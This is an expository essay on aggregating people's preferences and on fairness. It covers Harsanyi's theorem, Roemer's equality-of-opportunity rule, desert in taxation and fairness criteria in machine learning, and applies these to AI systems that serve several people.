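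They use ranks instead, scoring a policy by the share of all policies that a person likes less. There are infinitely many policies, so this share is a volume rather than a count. Each policy is a point in a many-dimensional solid, located by how often it takes each action in each situation. The policies that the person likes less lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid, and their share of its volume is the score. For two actions in a single situation, the solid is a line from "always do the first" to "always do the second".

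One of their methods, max-quantile fairness, picks a policy that makes the lowest of these ranks as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that each person prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies. The policy at the solid's centre of gravity has this property, because any flat cut through the centre leaves at least that share of the volume on each side. No higher share can be guaranteed in general, because if there are ℓ people and ℓ actions, and each person wants a different action, the best possible guarantee is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1). This is 50% for two people, 44% for three, and approaches 1/e as ℓ grows.

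In their experiments, the system monitored five warehouses to prevent incidents and could visit only one at a time. Each agent cared about certain warehouses, and a random factor determined the size of its penalties. With five agents who each cared about a different warehouse, adding up rewards produced a Gini index of 0.44 (0 means perfect equality). Helping the worst-off agent first produced 0.29, and max-quantile fairness and the Borda count both produced about 0.02. With ten agents who cared about random sets of warehouses, the index was 0.20 for adding up rewards, 0.21 for helping the worst-off first, 0.06 for max-quantile fairness and 0.10 for the Borda count. When the system added up rewards, it almost ignored one agent.

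These results show that the new methods work if the sizes of people's rewards mean nothing. But the experiment builds in this assumption twice, by drawing the sizes at random and by measuring inequality after rescaling everyone's results to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one agent's penalties are five times as large as another's because an incident would poison people, while the other agent would only lose some stock. Then the unequal result might be the right one, but it would score worse on the Gini index.

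Using ranks also makes the result depend on how the developer describes the system's options. Suppose the system can do only two things, one that Mira wants and one that Paul wants. Max-quantile fairness divides the time equally between them. Now suppose the developer adds a second way of doing what Mira wants, and neither person cares which way is used. More of the possible policies now favour Mira, so an equal division beats 75% of policies for Paul but only 25% for Mira. To make their ranks equal, the method cuts Paul's share to about 29%, although neither person's preferences or circumstances have changed.

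## Harsanyi's theorem: weighted sums, and where the weights come from

Cardinal utility didn't help the manager when she only compared divisions of the money two at a time. It helps more if she must also rank lotteries, such as a coin toss to decide which colleague gets the $700. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. He proved that society must then rank alternatives by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

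### From lotteries to a sum

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based their version of expected utility theory on a few axioms about how a person ranks lotteries. The most important is independence, which is unrelated to binary independence. If Mira prefers x to y, she must also prefer a chance of x, with z otherwise, to the same chance of y, with z otherwise. Another axiom, continuity, rules out sudden jumps in her ranking as the probabilities change. If her ranking satisfies both axioms and is complete and transitive, we can give each outcome a utility so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.

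We can infer these numbers from her choices. Suppose she is indifferent between $500 for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of $700 and a 1/3 chance of $300. Utilities of 6 for $700, 5 for $500 and 3 for $300 fit that choice, since 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 3 = 5. Paul's utilities of 5, 4 and 1 for the same amounts fit if he is indifferent when the chance of $700 is 3/4 and the chance of $300 is 1/4.

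If W is society's utility and uᵢ is person i's, the theorem says that there are weights aᵢ and a constant b such that

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

We can see why by comparing two coin tosses. The first leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), so one colleague gets 1 and the other gets nothing. The second leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0). Both tosses give Mira and Paul an expected utility of ½ each, so by Pareto indifference they are equally good. Since society also uses expected utility,

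½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0)

So raising Mira from 0 to 1 adds the same amount to W whether Paul has 0 or 1. Similarly, getting (½, 0) for sure is as good for each of them as an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 0), so raising Mira from 0 to ½ adds half as much to W as raising her from 0 to 1. A function with these two properties is a weighted sum plus a constant.

An egalitarian may object to the first step, because the second toss always leaves the colleagues equal and the first never does. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject Pareto principles for lotteries.

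Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers it to stronger conditions because it lets society prefer the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent. Negative weights are excluded if an alternative must be at least as good as another whenever nobody is worse off in it. Strong Pareto makes every weight positive.

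### A weight of four for the worker

The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Suppose the manager gives Mira a weight of 4 and Paul a weight of 1, because Mira did the work. The three divisions then score 24, 25 and 17, as they did under the earlier rule that favours the worker. The manager can still rank lotteries by their expected scores and satisfy strong Pareto. She could just as well give the weight of 4 to Paul because his father was ill.

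Harsanyi's premises exclude the extra point for alternatives in which pay followed effort, because it violates Pareto indifference. So within a single firm, effort can enter through the weights but not as a bonus for the outcome.

Sometimes the weights aren't unique. If Mira and Paul were a couple who pooled their money and always fared equally well, weights of 4 and 1 would produce the same ranking as weights of 1 and 4. The weights are unique only if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

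Sen objected that a proper derivation of utilitarianism should fix the weights independently of the utilities they apply to. Harsanyi's original theorem doesn't do this, because it starts from one profile of utilities and the weights could differ for another. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers this objection by proving the theorem for many profiles at once. His rule must rank all lotteries over at least three outcomes, for every profile of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If the rule satisfies Pareto indifference and binary independence, and society always uses expected utility, then the same weights apply in every profile. The proof uses linking profiles, as the welfarism theorem did, to show that the rule follows a single ordering of utility lists. That ordering inherits society's independence and continuity, so it is a weighted sum.

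But only utilities vary between Mongin's profiles, so a manager can give Mira a weight of 4 in all of them, for any reason, and still satisfy his conditions. Mongin obtains equal weights by adding standard anonymity. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) does the same in a setting where people's preferences stay fixed and only the numbers that represent them vary. But adding standard anonymity means assuming from the start that Mira's work is irrelevant.

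Arguing for that conclusion requires letting the work records vary between profiles too. The welfarism theorem then rules out using weights of 4 and 1 in Mira's firm but 1 and 4 in Paul's, and joint anonymity makes the weights equal. But a manager who never compares alternatives with different pasts can still give the worker the larger weight.

### Equal weights, on which scale?

A manager who wants to give everyone equal weight must still choose a scale for each person's utilities. A person's choices between lotteries determine their utilities except for the zero point and the unit, so we can multiply all of Mira's utilities by 4 and they will still represent the same preferences.

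| | $500 each | $700 to Mira, $300 to Paul | $300 to Mira, $700 to Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's utility | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Mira's utility, rescaled | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Paul's utility | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum with Mira's first row | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Sum with Mira's rescaled row | 24 | 25 | 17 |

Both of Mira's rows represent her willingness to swap a certain $500 for a 2/3 chance of $700. But equal weights favour the equal split if we use the first row, and $700 for Mira if we use the second. Giving the rescaled row equal weight is the same as giving the original a weight of 4. A manager could therefore reward effort while claiming to count everyone equally, by choosing units that favour Mira.

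Anonymity prevents this only if someone has already put the utilities on a common scale. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe this scaling as a preparatory stage in which an observer selects utility functions that are comparable between people, and they warn that other observers may disagree with the selection. Mongin rejects deriving unequal weights from a single profile and then rescaling everyone's utilities to make the weights equal. The rule's form would then depend on a choice of units that no axiom justifies.

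Once the rule follows a single ordering of utility lists, society's independence axiom commits it to comparing gains and losses between people. Suppose society prefers (5, 4) to (6, 1), although the second list would give Mira 1 more and Paul 3 less. If we mix each list half and half with (10, 0), we get (7.5, 2) and (8, 0.5), and society must still prefer the first. Mixing halves Mira's possible gain and Paul's possible loss and shifts their levels by different amounts, but it can't change the ranking. Mongin proves that, under welfarism, independence is equivalent to using comparisons of gains and losses but not of levels.

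Mongin suggests that the theorem is most useful as a negative argument. It shows that someone who accepts strong Pareto, binary independence and expected utility cannot consistently favour the worst-off rule when judging how to distribute income.

The philosopher John Broome thinks we can get comparisons between people from the weighted sum itself. Nebel explains in an online comment that, on Broome's view, when we judge whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we also settle how the two benefits compare. We therefore don't need a separate step to compare them first, though the view presupposes that comparisons are possible.

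The manager wants to say that Mira's gain from the extra $200 is smaller than Paul's loss but counts for more because of Mira's evenings. The manager can't say this if, as on Broome's idea, a gain is larger because it counts for more. To express her view, the manager needs a measure of each person's gain or loss that doesn't come from the ranking she is trying to justify.

### Is the sum utilitarian?

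Sen asks for a similar measure in his best-known objection. He accepts that social utility is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, but he denies that these must measure well-being. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) explains that he and Sen both treat expected utility theory as ordinal in their criticism, whereas utilitarianism needs cardinal utility. Expected utility theory starts from a ranking of lotteries, and other numbers can represent the same ranking, even if we can no longer evaluate a lottery by averaging them.

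Suppose the squares of the numbers in the original table measure how well off Mira and Paul are.

| | $500 each | $700 to Mira, $300 to Paul | $300 to Mira, $700 to Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being (Mira, Paul) | (25, 16) | (36, 1) | (9, 25) |
| Total well-being | 41 | 37 | 34 |
| Sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities | 9 | 7 | 8 |

Harsanyi's sum now adds the square roots of people's well-being. It ranks giving Paul $700 above giving Mira $700, although total well-being is higher if Mira gets the money. This rule gives extra weight to the worse off, and a utilitarian would reject it. Mira's behaviour is consistent with this reading of the numbers. Her 2/3 chance of $700 has an expected well-being of 27, and she is willing to swap it for a certain 25 because she dislikes risk.

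Harsanyi replied that Sen's proposal was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He saw no point in refusing to call people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities their welfare if society maximises a sum of those utilities. But this assumes that attitudes to risk should determine how much a gain is worth. Mongin notes that most decision theorists deny that these utilities measure how intense a person's preferences are, and that the evidence mostly supports the theorists. He thinks only a normative claim could link the utilities to preference intensity.

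Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way, arguing that before decision theory existed, words like "well-being" didn't pick out one precise scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no fact about whether the numbers should be 5 and 6 or 25 and 36. If so, Harsanyi was free to choose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on it, and the dispute is about what words like "well-being" mean.

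That answers the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities, but it doesn't help a manager decide how much priority to give someone with a bad start in life. If we use Harsanyi's scale, his sum gives no priority to the worse off. If we use the squares, the same sum gives them a lot of priority. The divisions are ranked the same either way, because people's attitudes to risk already helped determine the ranking. A person's caution about gambles with her own money seems a poor guide to how much others owe the disadvantaged.

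Fleurbaey and Mongin start with an observer who already uses total well-being to rank outcomes that involve no risk, and ask what Harsanyi's theorem adds. The table above is a problem for this observer because the two sums rank the unequal divisions differently. If the outcomes are varied enough, the two rankings can always match only if each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is their well-being on another scale. A utilitarian can use this result to decide how to treat risk, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to become a utilitarian.

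### Tossing a coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise, that society should satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose the firm has one promotion to give, and Mira and Paul want and deserve it equally. Getting it is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. With equal weights, giving it to Mira, giving it to Paul, and tossing a coin all score 1. But many people think the toss is better because it gives both of them a chance.

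No choice of weights can capture this. A lottery's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. For example, if Mira has a weight of 4, promoting her scores 4 and the toss scores 2.5. Diamond's case is a counterexample to independence at the level of society, even if every individual satisfies it.

A defender of Harsanyi can describe the outcomes in more detail. Missing a promotion after a fair toss is different from missing it because the manager chose Mira. If the second is worse for Paul, his utility might be −0.2, so promoting Mira outright scores 0.8 and the toss scores 1. Preferring the toss is then consistent with the theorem. But suppose Paul never finds out how the manager decided, and the method makes no difference to his life. Someone who still prefers the toss values the procedure apart from its effect on anyone, which Pareto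 indifference rules out.

Another reply is that if the coin lands in Mira's favour, the manager has to promote her, just as she would have done without the toss. If tossing a coin is better than promoting Mira, it seems that the manager should toss again, and never stop. Diamond's supporters can answer that Paul has now had his chance. That is a good answer, but it depends on what has already happened, as did the case for rewarding Mira's evenings.

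### When the people an AI serves disagree about the facts

The theorem appeals to AI researchers because it reduces the problem of serving several people to choosing a list of weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this reduction fails if the people have different beliefs. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

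If the robot always divides the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. They would both choose this policy in advance, which amounts to a bet on the cake's color.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Once it has seen the cake, its choice depends only on the utilities, which are the same for both colours. It always gives Alice the whole cake if she has more than two thirds of the total weight, always gives it to Bob if she has less than a third, and divides it if her share is in between. At exactly two thirds, it could give Alice the whole cake when it is red and half when it is green, but Bob would then expect a utility of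 only 18. Critch and Russell prove that every policy with fixed weights leaves at least one of the two worse off than the bet.

Under a Pareto-optimal policy, where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, the robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it isn't. If the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, dividing it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If each had been only 60% sure, giving Alice the whole cake would have scored 18, so the robot would have divided it.

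The weights here depend on who predicted correctly, which is a non-welfare attribute. A correct prediction could reflect effort, if Alice studied the bakery's habits, or circumstance, if she could afford a better forecast, and the policy treats both the same. An AI system that served a rich country and a poor one under this policy might, with both countries' consent, gradually shift its priorities towards the country with better data.

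The value of that consent depends on whether the beliefs behind it are accurate. If the cake is equally likely to be either colour, the bet gives each of them an expected utility of 15, less than the 20 each would get by dividing the cake. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own, but those beliefs could still be wrong. Pitis points out that such a bargain is bad for society when the AI system is better informed than the people it serves, and recommends trying to agree on the probabilities first. When everyone has the same beliefs, Critch and Russell's result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

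### When some people are more patient than others

Pitis shows that fixed weights also fail if people discount the future at different rates. The example has a single agent with two objectives, but the same mathematics applies to two people. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the play objective halves the value of everything for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, and the work objective reduces value by only 10% a day. Giving both objectives the same weight produces these totals:

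| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

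The agent goes wrong by returning to equal weights every morning. Today's plan counted tomorrow's play at 0.5 of its value and tomorrow's work at 0.9. If the agent keeps those weights the next day, another day of play followed by work scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working immediately scores 2.70, so the agent works, as planned.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an action usually depends only on the current situation and the action. With such rewards, no method of combining arbitrary objectives can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, give every objective some influence, and produce an agent that always carries out its plans, unless the objectives discount the future equally. Pitis proposes letting the combined reward also depend on what has happened before, which requires one extra parameter for each objective.

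If the two objectives belong to different people, keeping to the plan disadvantages the impatient one. The patient person's relative weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day, so after ten days it is about 357 times its starting value. Equal weights on the first day leave the impatient person with almost no influence by the second week, however badly off they are by then. Pitis also considers a strategy called historical discounting, which gives up some of the system's consistency over time to treat later generations more fairly.

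## Effort and circumstance as reasons: equality of opportunity and its internal conflict

Harsanyi's theorem allows the manager to give Mira a weight of 4 but gives her no reason to. The best-known reasons come from philosophers who want equality but think people should be held responsible for some of what happens to them. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin proposed that society should equalise people's resources, including talents and other endowments they did not choose, and let them live with the results of their preferences. G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson thought this held people responsible for too much, because upbringing also shapes preferences. Cohen wanted to compensate only for losses of well-being "not in some way traceable to the individual's choices" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Maniquet 2006, *Compensation and Responsibility*).

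Suppose Paul grew up among wine merchants and can't enjoy a cheap bottle. A welfarist who favours the worse off may give him extra money for wine. Dworkin wouldn't, but Cohen might if Paul never chose the taste. Yoshihara's *On Non-Welfarist Social Ordering Functions* (2008) summarises the complaint that Dworkin and Sen share, which is that welfarism disregards what kind of preference is being satisfied.

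These philosophers would let Mira keep whatever she earns from her evenings, but Fleurbaey and Maniquet find no philosopher in this tradition who explicitly argues for transferring extra money to people like her because they used their freedom well. Paul didn't choose his father's illness, but he did choose to do the nursing himself, so the manager has to decide how much of Paul's month was a choice.

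Dworkin suggested setting compensation by imagining an insurance market in which everyone has the same money and knows their own preferences, but not which talents or handicaps they will have. Society then makes the transfers that their insurance would have made. As Fleurbaey and Maniquet report, the economist John Roemer showed that this can take money from the people it is meant to help. Suppose that *m* dollars give a healthy person a utility of √*m* and a disabled person half as much, and that each state is equally likely. If the average across the two states must be $100, someone who maximises expected utility will choose to have $160 if healthy and only $40 if disabled, because money adds more to their utility when they are healthy. A utilitarian government would divide the money the same way.

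### Choosing badly, and being asked about it

Cohen's principle is harsh on people who choose badly. If a motorcyclist turns down insurance, crashes and can't pay for treatment, his loss is traceable to his own choice. Most people would treat him anyway. A defender can say that justice isn't the only reason to help someone, or can guarantee everyone a minimum and apply the principle only above it. Both replies seem right to me only if the minimum is generous, and a generous minimum makes what people receive depend less on whether they are responsible for their losses.

 

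Applying the principle to individuals also means judging them. The manager would have to ask whether Paul's father really needed him, and whether a sister could have gone instead. To get help, a claimant would have to persuade the benefits office that he is untalented rather than lazy. A welfarist's questions can be just as personal, but they aren't about blame.

Effort depends partly on circumstance. A child whose home has no books, or no quiet room, will probably study less. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) challenges Dworkin by asking whether people should be held responsible for preferences that their childhood gave them, if they aren't held responsible for their family background. He tries to deal with this problem in his own rule.

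### Comparing people with others who started alike

Roemer's rule works as follows.

1. Choose an outcome, such as wages, and list the circumstances for which people don't answer. People with the same circumstances form a type.
2. Rank the people in each type by effort. Someone who tries harder than 90% of their own type counts as having tried as hard as someone who does so in any other type.
3. At each rank, find the type with the lowest outcome.
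4. Average these lowest outcomes over all ranks, and choose the policy with the highest average.

If v_t(p, φ) is the outcome under policy φ of someone in type t at rank p, where p runs from 0 to 1, the rule chooses the φ that maximises

∫₀¹ min_t v_t(p, φ) dp

Suppose children in an advantaged type study between 1 and 2 hours a day, spread evenly over that range, and children in a disadvantaged type study between 0.25 and 1.25 hours. A disadvantaged child who studies 1.25 hours is at the top of their type, while an advantaged child who studies the same amount is only a quarter of the way up theirs. Roemer concludes that the disadvantaged child tried very hard and the advantaged child did not.

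Now compare two policies for a population in which half of each type makes a high effort and half a low one.

| | Disadvantaged, low effort | Disadvantaged, high effort | Advantaged, low effort | Advantaged, high effort | Roemer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Policy 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Under policy 1, the lowest outcomes at the two effort levels are 2 and 4, which average 3. Under policy 2, they are 2 and 6, which average 4. But both policies produce the same four outcomes, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so every anonymous welfarist rule ranks them equally. Policy 2 is better only if it matters that the 6 goes to someone who started badly and worked hard.

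Roemer's rule violates standard anonymity but satisfies joint anonymity. As long as everyone's type and effort stay fixed, it also satisfies Pareto indifference and weak Pareto, so Kaplow and Shavell's argument doesn't apply to it. In this respect it resembles the rule that counts the worker's utility four times.

### Applying the rule without observing effort

Applying the rule doesn't require interviewing Paul, because Roemer assumes that more effort always means a better outcome. A person's rank by outcome within their type is therefore also their rank by effort. As a result, everything missing from the list of circumstances counts as effort, including talent and luck. *Egalitarianism, option luck* argues that people should never be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky. Roemer admits that his method can't separate luck from effort, and he calls the assumption politically conservative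 because it makes the recommended compensation smaller.

Even so, the compensation can be large. Roemer and the economist Julian Betts applied the rule to American men who were in secondary school in the late 1960s, when schools spent about $2,500 a year per pupil in 1989 dollars. If parents' education were the only circumstance considered, schools following the rule would have spent $5,360 on each boy with the least educated parents and $1,110 on each boy with the most educated. They estimated that average wages would have risen by 2.6%.

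This policy would have done little about racial inequality, reducing black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth only from 38.1% to 35.3%. When Roemer and Betts added race to the circumstances, spending on black pupils with better-educated parents rose to $16,260, while white pupils with better-educated parents got $679. Black pupils with less-educated parents got $8,840, because the estimated effect of spending on their wages was extremely low. Even a rule designed to compensate for circumstances can therefore give a type less because help has less effect on it.

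Changing the list of circumstances can also reverse a recommendation. In a comparison of national tax systems, Roemer and his colleagues found that the Netherlands had a marginal tax rate of 53%. The rule recommended 47% when parents' education was the only circumstance and 70% when IQ was added, so whether the Dutch rate was too high or too low depended on whether people were held responsible for their IQ.

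David Jenkins objects that the rule compares effort between people in radically unequal situations as if this raised no difficulty. Where almost nobody finishes school, for example, the few who do may have finished because of one encouraging teacher, in which case their high rank measures luck. Ranking effort within each type also means that no type can count as trying harder than another on average. Roemer wants that result because he regards the spread of effort within a type as a fact about the type. But someone who thinks people are partly responsible for habits they share with their neighbours will find that result too generous.

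### Two ways of not minding inequality

Roemer describes his rule as egalitarian about circumstances and utilitarian about effort. Fleurbaey and Maniquet show how much the utilitarian half matters with an example in which a person's outcome is multiplied by their effort. Background and effort are each 1 or 3, the four resulting groups are the same size, and there are 4 units of money per person.

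| | Disadvantaged, low effort | Disadvantaged, high effort | Advantaged, low effort | Advantaged, high effort | Roemer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources: money | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | |
| Equal resources: outcome | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Highest score: money | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 | |
| Highest score: outcome | 1 | 30 | 3 | 30 | 15.5 |

The equal-resources policy compensates for background and then lets effort have its natural effect. Roemer's score, by contrast, is highest when people who make little effort get no money, because a unit of money adds 3 to a hard worker's outcome and only 1 to anyone else's. This leaves the two low-effort groups with unequal outcomes of 1 and 3. So someone who accepts inequalities due to effort still has to decide whether society should leave them alone or widen them whenever that raises the total. Most people who say effort should count probably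 have the equal-resources policy in mind.

A table of outcomes can't show which of these policies a government is following, even if it lists everyone's background and effort. Suppose the multiplier in the outcome formula were instead effort² / 2. To produce the neutral policy's outcomes of 6 and 18, the government would have to penalise effort, giving disadvantaged people 11 units if they made little effort and 3 if they made a lot.

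The economist Dirk Van de gaer proposed averaging the outcomes within each type first and then looking at the type with the lowest average. His rule agrees with Roemer's about policies 1 and 2, but not about these:

| | Disadvantaged, low effort | Disadvantaged, high effort | Advantaged, low effort | Advantaged, high effort | Roemer's score | Van de gaer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 3 | 2 | 30 | 20 | 26 | 14 | 16 |
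| Policy 4 | 1 | 29 | 25 | 29 | 15 | 15 |

Roemer's rule chooses policy 4, although that policy makes every disadvantaged person worse off. At high effort, the advantaged have the lowest outcome under policy 3, so the rule gives priority to raising their outcome. Van de gaer's rule avoids this, but its ranking doesn't depend on whether equal effort brings equal outcomes. If low and high effort bring one type 2 and 30, the rule gives the same score whether they bring the other type 2 and 30 or 30 and 2. Roemer mentions Van de gaer's formula as an alternative and says he has no strong preference between the two.

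### Equal outcomes or equal transfers

Preserving the effects of effort raises its own difficulty. In *Redistribution and compensation*, Fleurbaey and Bossert (1996) look for ways to remove the effect of some characteristics on income while preserving the effect of others. Two principles seem to express this aim: people who make the same effort should end up with the same outcome, and people in the same circumstances should get the same transfer.

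Suppose a person's outcome is circumstance times effort, plus a transfer, and that circumstance and effort are again 1 or 3. Before any transfers, the disadvantaged have 1 at low effort and 3 at high effort, while the advantaged have 3 and 9. To equalise outcomes at low effort, the disadvantaged must receive 2 more than the advantaged. At high effort, they must receive 6 more. But if everyone in the same circumstances gets the same transfer, the difference between the two groups' transfers can't be both 2 and 6.

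The two principles conflict because circumstances multiply the effect of effort. If the outcome were circumstance *plus* effort, the gap would be 2 at both levels and one pair of transfers would satisfy both. Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that, when transfers add to the outcome, the principles are compatible only if the effects of circumstance and effort also add together. A good school or a well-connected family probably makes effort more productive, so the conflict is likely to be common.

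Economists have proposed compromises that satisfy one principle fully and the other in a special case. Conditional equality sets transfers so that everyone would have the same outcome if they all made the same reference effort. With a reference effort of 2, the outcomes before transfers would be 2 and 6, so each disadvantaged person receives 2 and each advantaged person pays 2. Egalitarian equivalence gives each person what their own effort would have produced in a shared reference circumstance, then adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone to balance the budget.

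| Final outcome | Disadvantaged, low effort | Disadvantaged, high effort | Advantaged, low effort | Advantaged, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Conditional equality, reference effort 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference circumstance 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference circumstance 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference circumstance 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

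Conditional equality compensates the disadvantaged too much at low effort and too little at high effort. Egalitarian equivalence always gives equal outcomes for equal effort, but the reference circumstance determines whether high effort brings an extra 2, 4 or 6. One person's extra effort never makes anyone else worse off if the reference is the worst circumstance, and never makes anyone else better off if it is the best. Averaging the results for every circumstance or effort level found in the population avoids the need to pick a reference, and here it gives the same outcomes as a reference of 2.

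Anyone whose main complaint is about unequal starts should prefer egalitarian equivalence. Under conditional equality, two people who work equally hard end up with 5 and 7 only because one of them started badly. Defenders of equal transfers can reply that people are responsible for their effort, so they can't complain if unusually high or low effort leaves them with more or less than others. Their reply explains why one disadvantaged person has 3 and another 5, but not why the hard-working one has less than an equally hard-working advantaged person. Equal transfers do have a practical advantage, because a government needs to know only people's circumstances to make them.

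### Taxes that depend on desert

Economists have also tried to bring desert into tax policy. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) give each person's gains and losses, measured in money, a weight that can reflect fairness as well as utility. A tax system is optimal if no small, budget-neutral reform would produce weighted gains greater than the weighted losses. They say that suitable weights can represent views such as libertarianism and equality of opportunity. A government could, for instance, give more weight to people who work hard.

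*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (Sher 2024) shows that judging small reforms this way also commits a government to comparisons between very different tax systems. Those comparisons are inconsistent unless the weights have a utilitarian structure.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a dollar for Mira has a weight of 2 while she works evenings and 1 while she doesn't, and a dollar for Paul always has a weight of 1.5. Suppose also that Mira's evening pay exactly makes up for the effort, so that she is equally well off whether or not she works evenings, and that her tax is the same in both cases.

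1. While Mira works evenings, the government cuts her tax by $1 and raises Paul's by $1. The weighted sum rises by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.
2. The government introduces a tiny tax on evening work, and Mira stops. Nobody is better or worse off.
3. The government raises Mira's tax by $1 and cuts Paul's by $1. The weighted sum rises by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
4. The government abolishes the tax on evening work, and Mira goes back to it. Again, nobody is better or worse off.

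The tax system is now the same as at the start, although two of the changes were improvements and none made things worse. This happens because Mira's weight depends on something the taxes can change. If it depended on work she had already done, or on her parents' education, it would stay the same throughout, and the government would be maximising a weighted sum of gains. Sher's result is therefore a serious problem for rewarding effort through future taxes, but much less of one for compensating people for a bad start.

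### Equality of opportunity in machine learning

Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, applied these ideas to fair prediction. They treat membership of a group, such as a race or sex, as a circumstance, and define effort as whatever a person is held responsible for. Under these definitions, several common fairness criteria are versions of equality of opportunity that differ in what counts as effort.

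Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Of 100 applicants from each of two groups, 80 in the first and 40 in the second would repay. In each group, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, which satisfies a criterion called equality of odds. If people are held responsible for whether they repay, the model also treats equal effort equally. But it approves 76 people from the first group and 48 from the second, so it violates statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates. Parity is the natural criterion if nobody is held responsible for the difference in repayment.

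Roemer's way of measuring effort also favors parity. If the bank treats people alike when they hold the same rank within their groups, it must approve the same share of each group. Approving the top 62 in each would keep the total number of loans the same, but at least 22 of the loans in the second group would go to people who can't repay. A default may leave them worse off than having no loan, so equal approval rates needn't mean equal benefits.

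Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make a broader criticism of fairness constraints. Such constraints let a policymaker decide what to equalise, but can't express how much good a system does overall. They propose that models used in social settings should maximise

E[w(x) u(x, y; π)]

Here x stands for a person's recorded features, y for the fact that the model predicts, π for the policy that uses the predictions, and u for the person's utility. A planner chooses the weights w. Training a model for accuracy is a special case in which everyone has the same weight and gets a utility of 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from a wrong one. Rosenfeld and Xu suggest that a planner could use the weights to help people on low incomes, favour a social group or guarantee everyone a minimum. These aims concern circumstances and outcomes, but the features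 could also include effort.

Giving a disadvantaged group more weight can match Roemer's rule in some cases. If the disadvantaged have a weight of 2 and the advantaged 1, policy 1 totals 26 and policy 2 totals 28, so the weighted sum favors policy 2, as Roemer's rule does. But if the two groups swapped positions under policy 1, so that the disadvantaged got 6 and 8 and the advantaged got 2 and 4, the weighted total would rise to 34. Roemer's rule would still score the policy at 3, because it counts only the outcomes of whichever type is worse off.

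Weights for effort are riskier, because people can change how much effort they make. Suppose a school gives students who study long hours a weight of 2 and others a weight of 1. A model that gets a student to study long hours and leaves her with a utility of 5 scores 10, while one that lets her study less and leaves her with a utility of 6 scores 6. The school would choose the first model even if every student were worse off under it. A weight for parents' education doesn't create this problem, because the model can't change how educated a student's parents are.

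## Pooled human feedback: what is lost when its givers are not told apart

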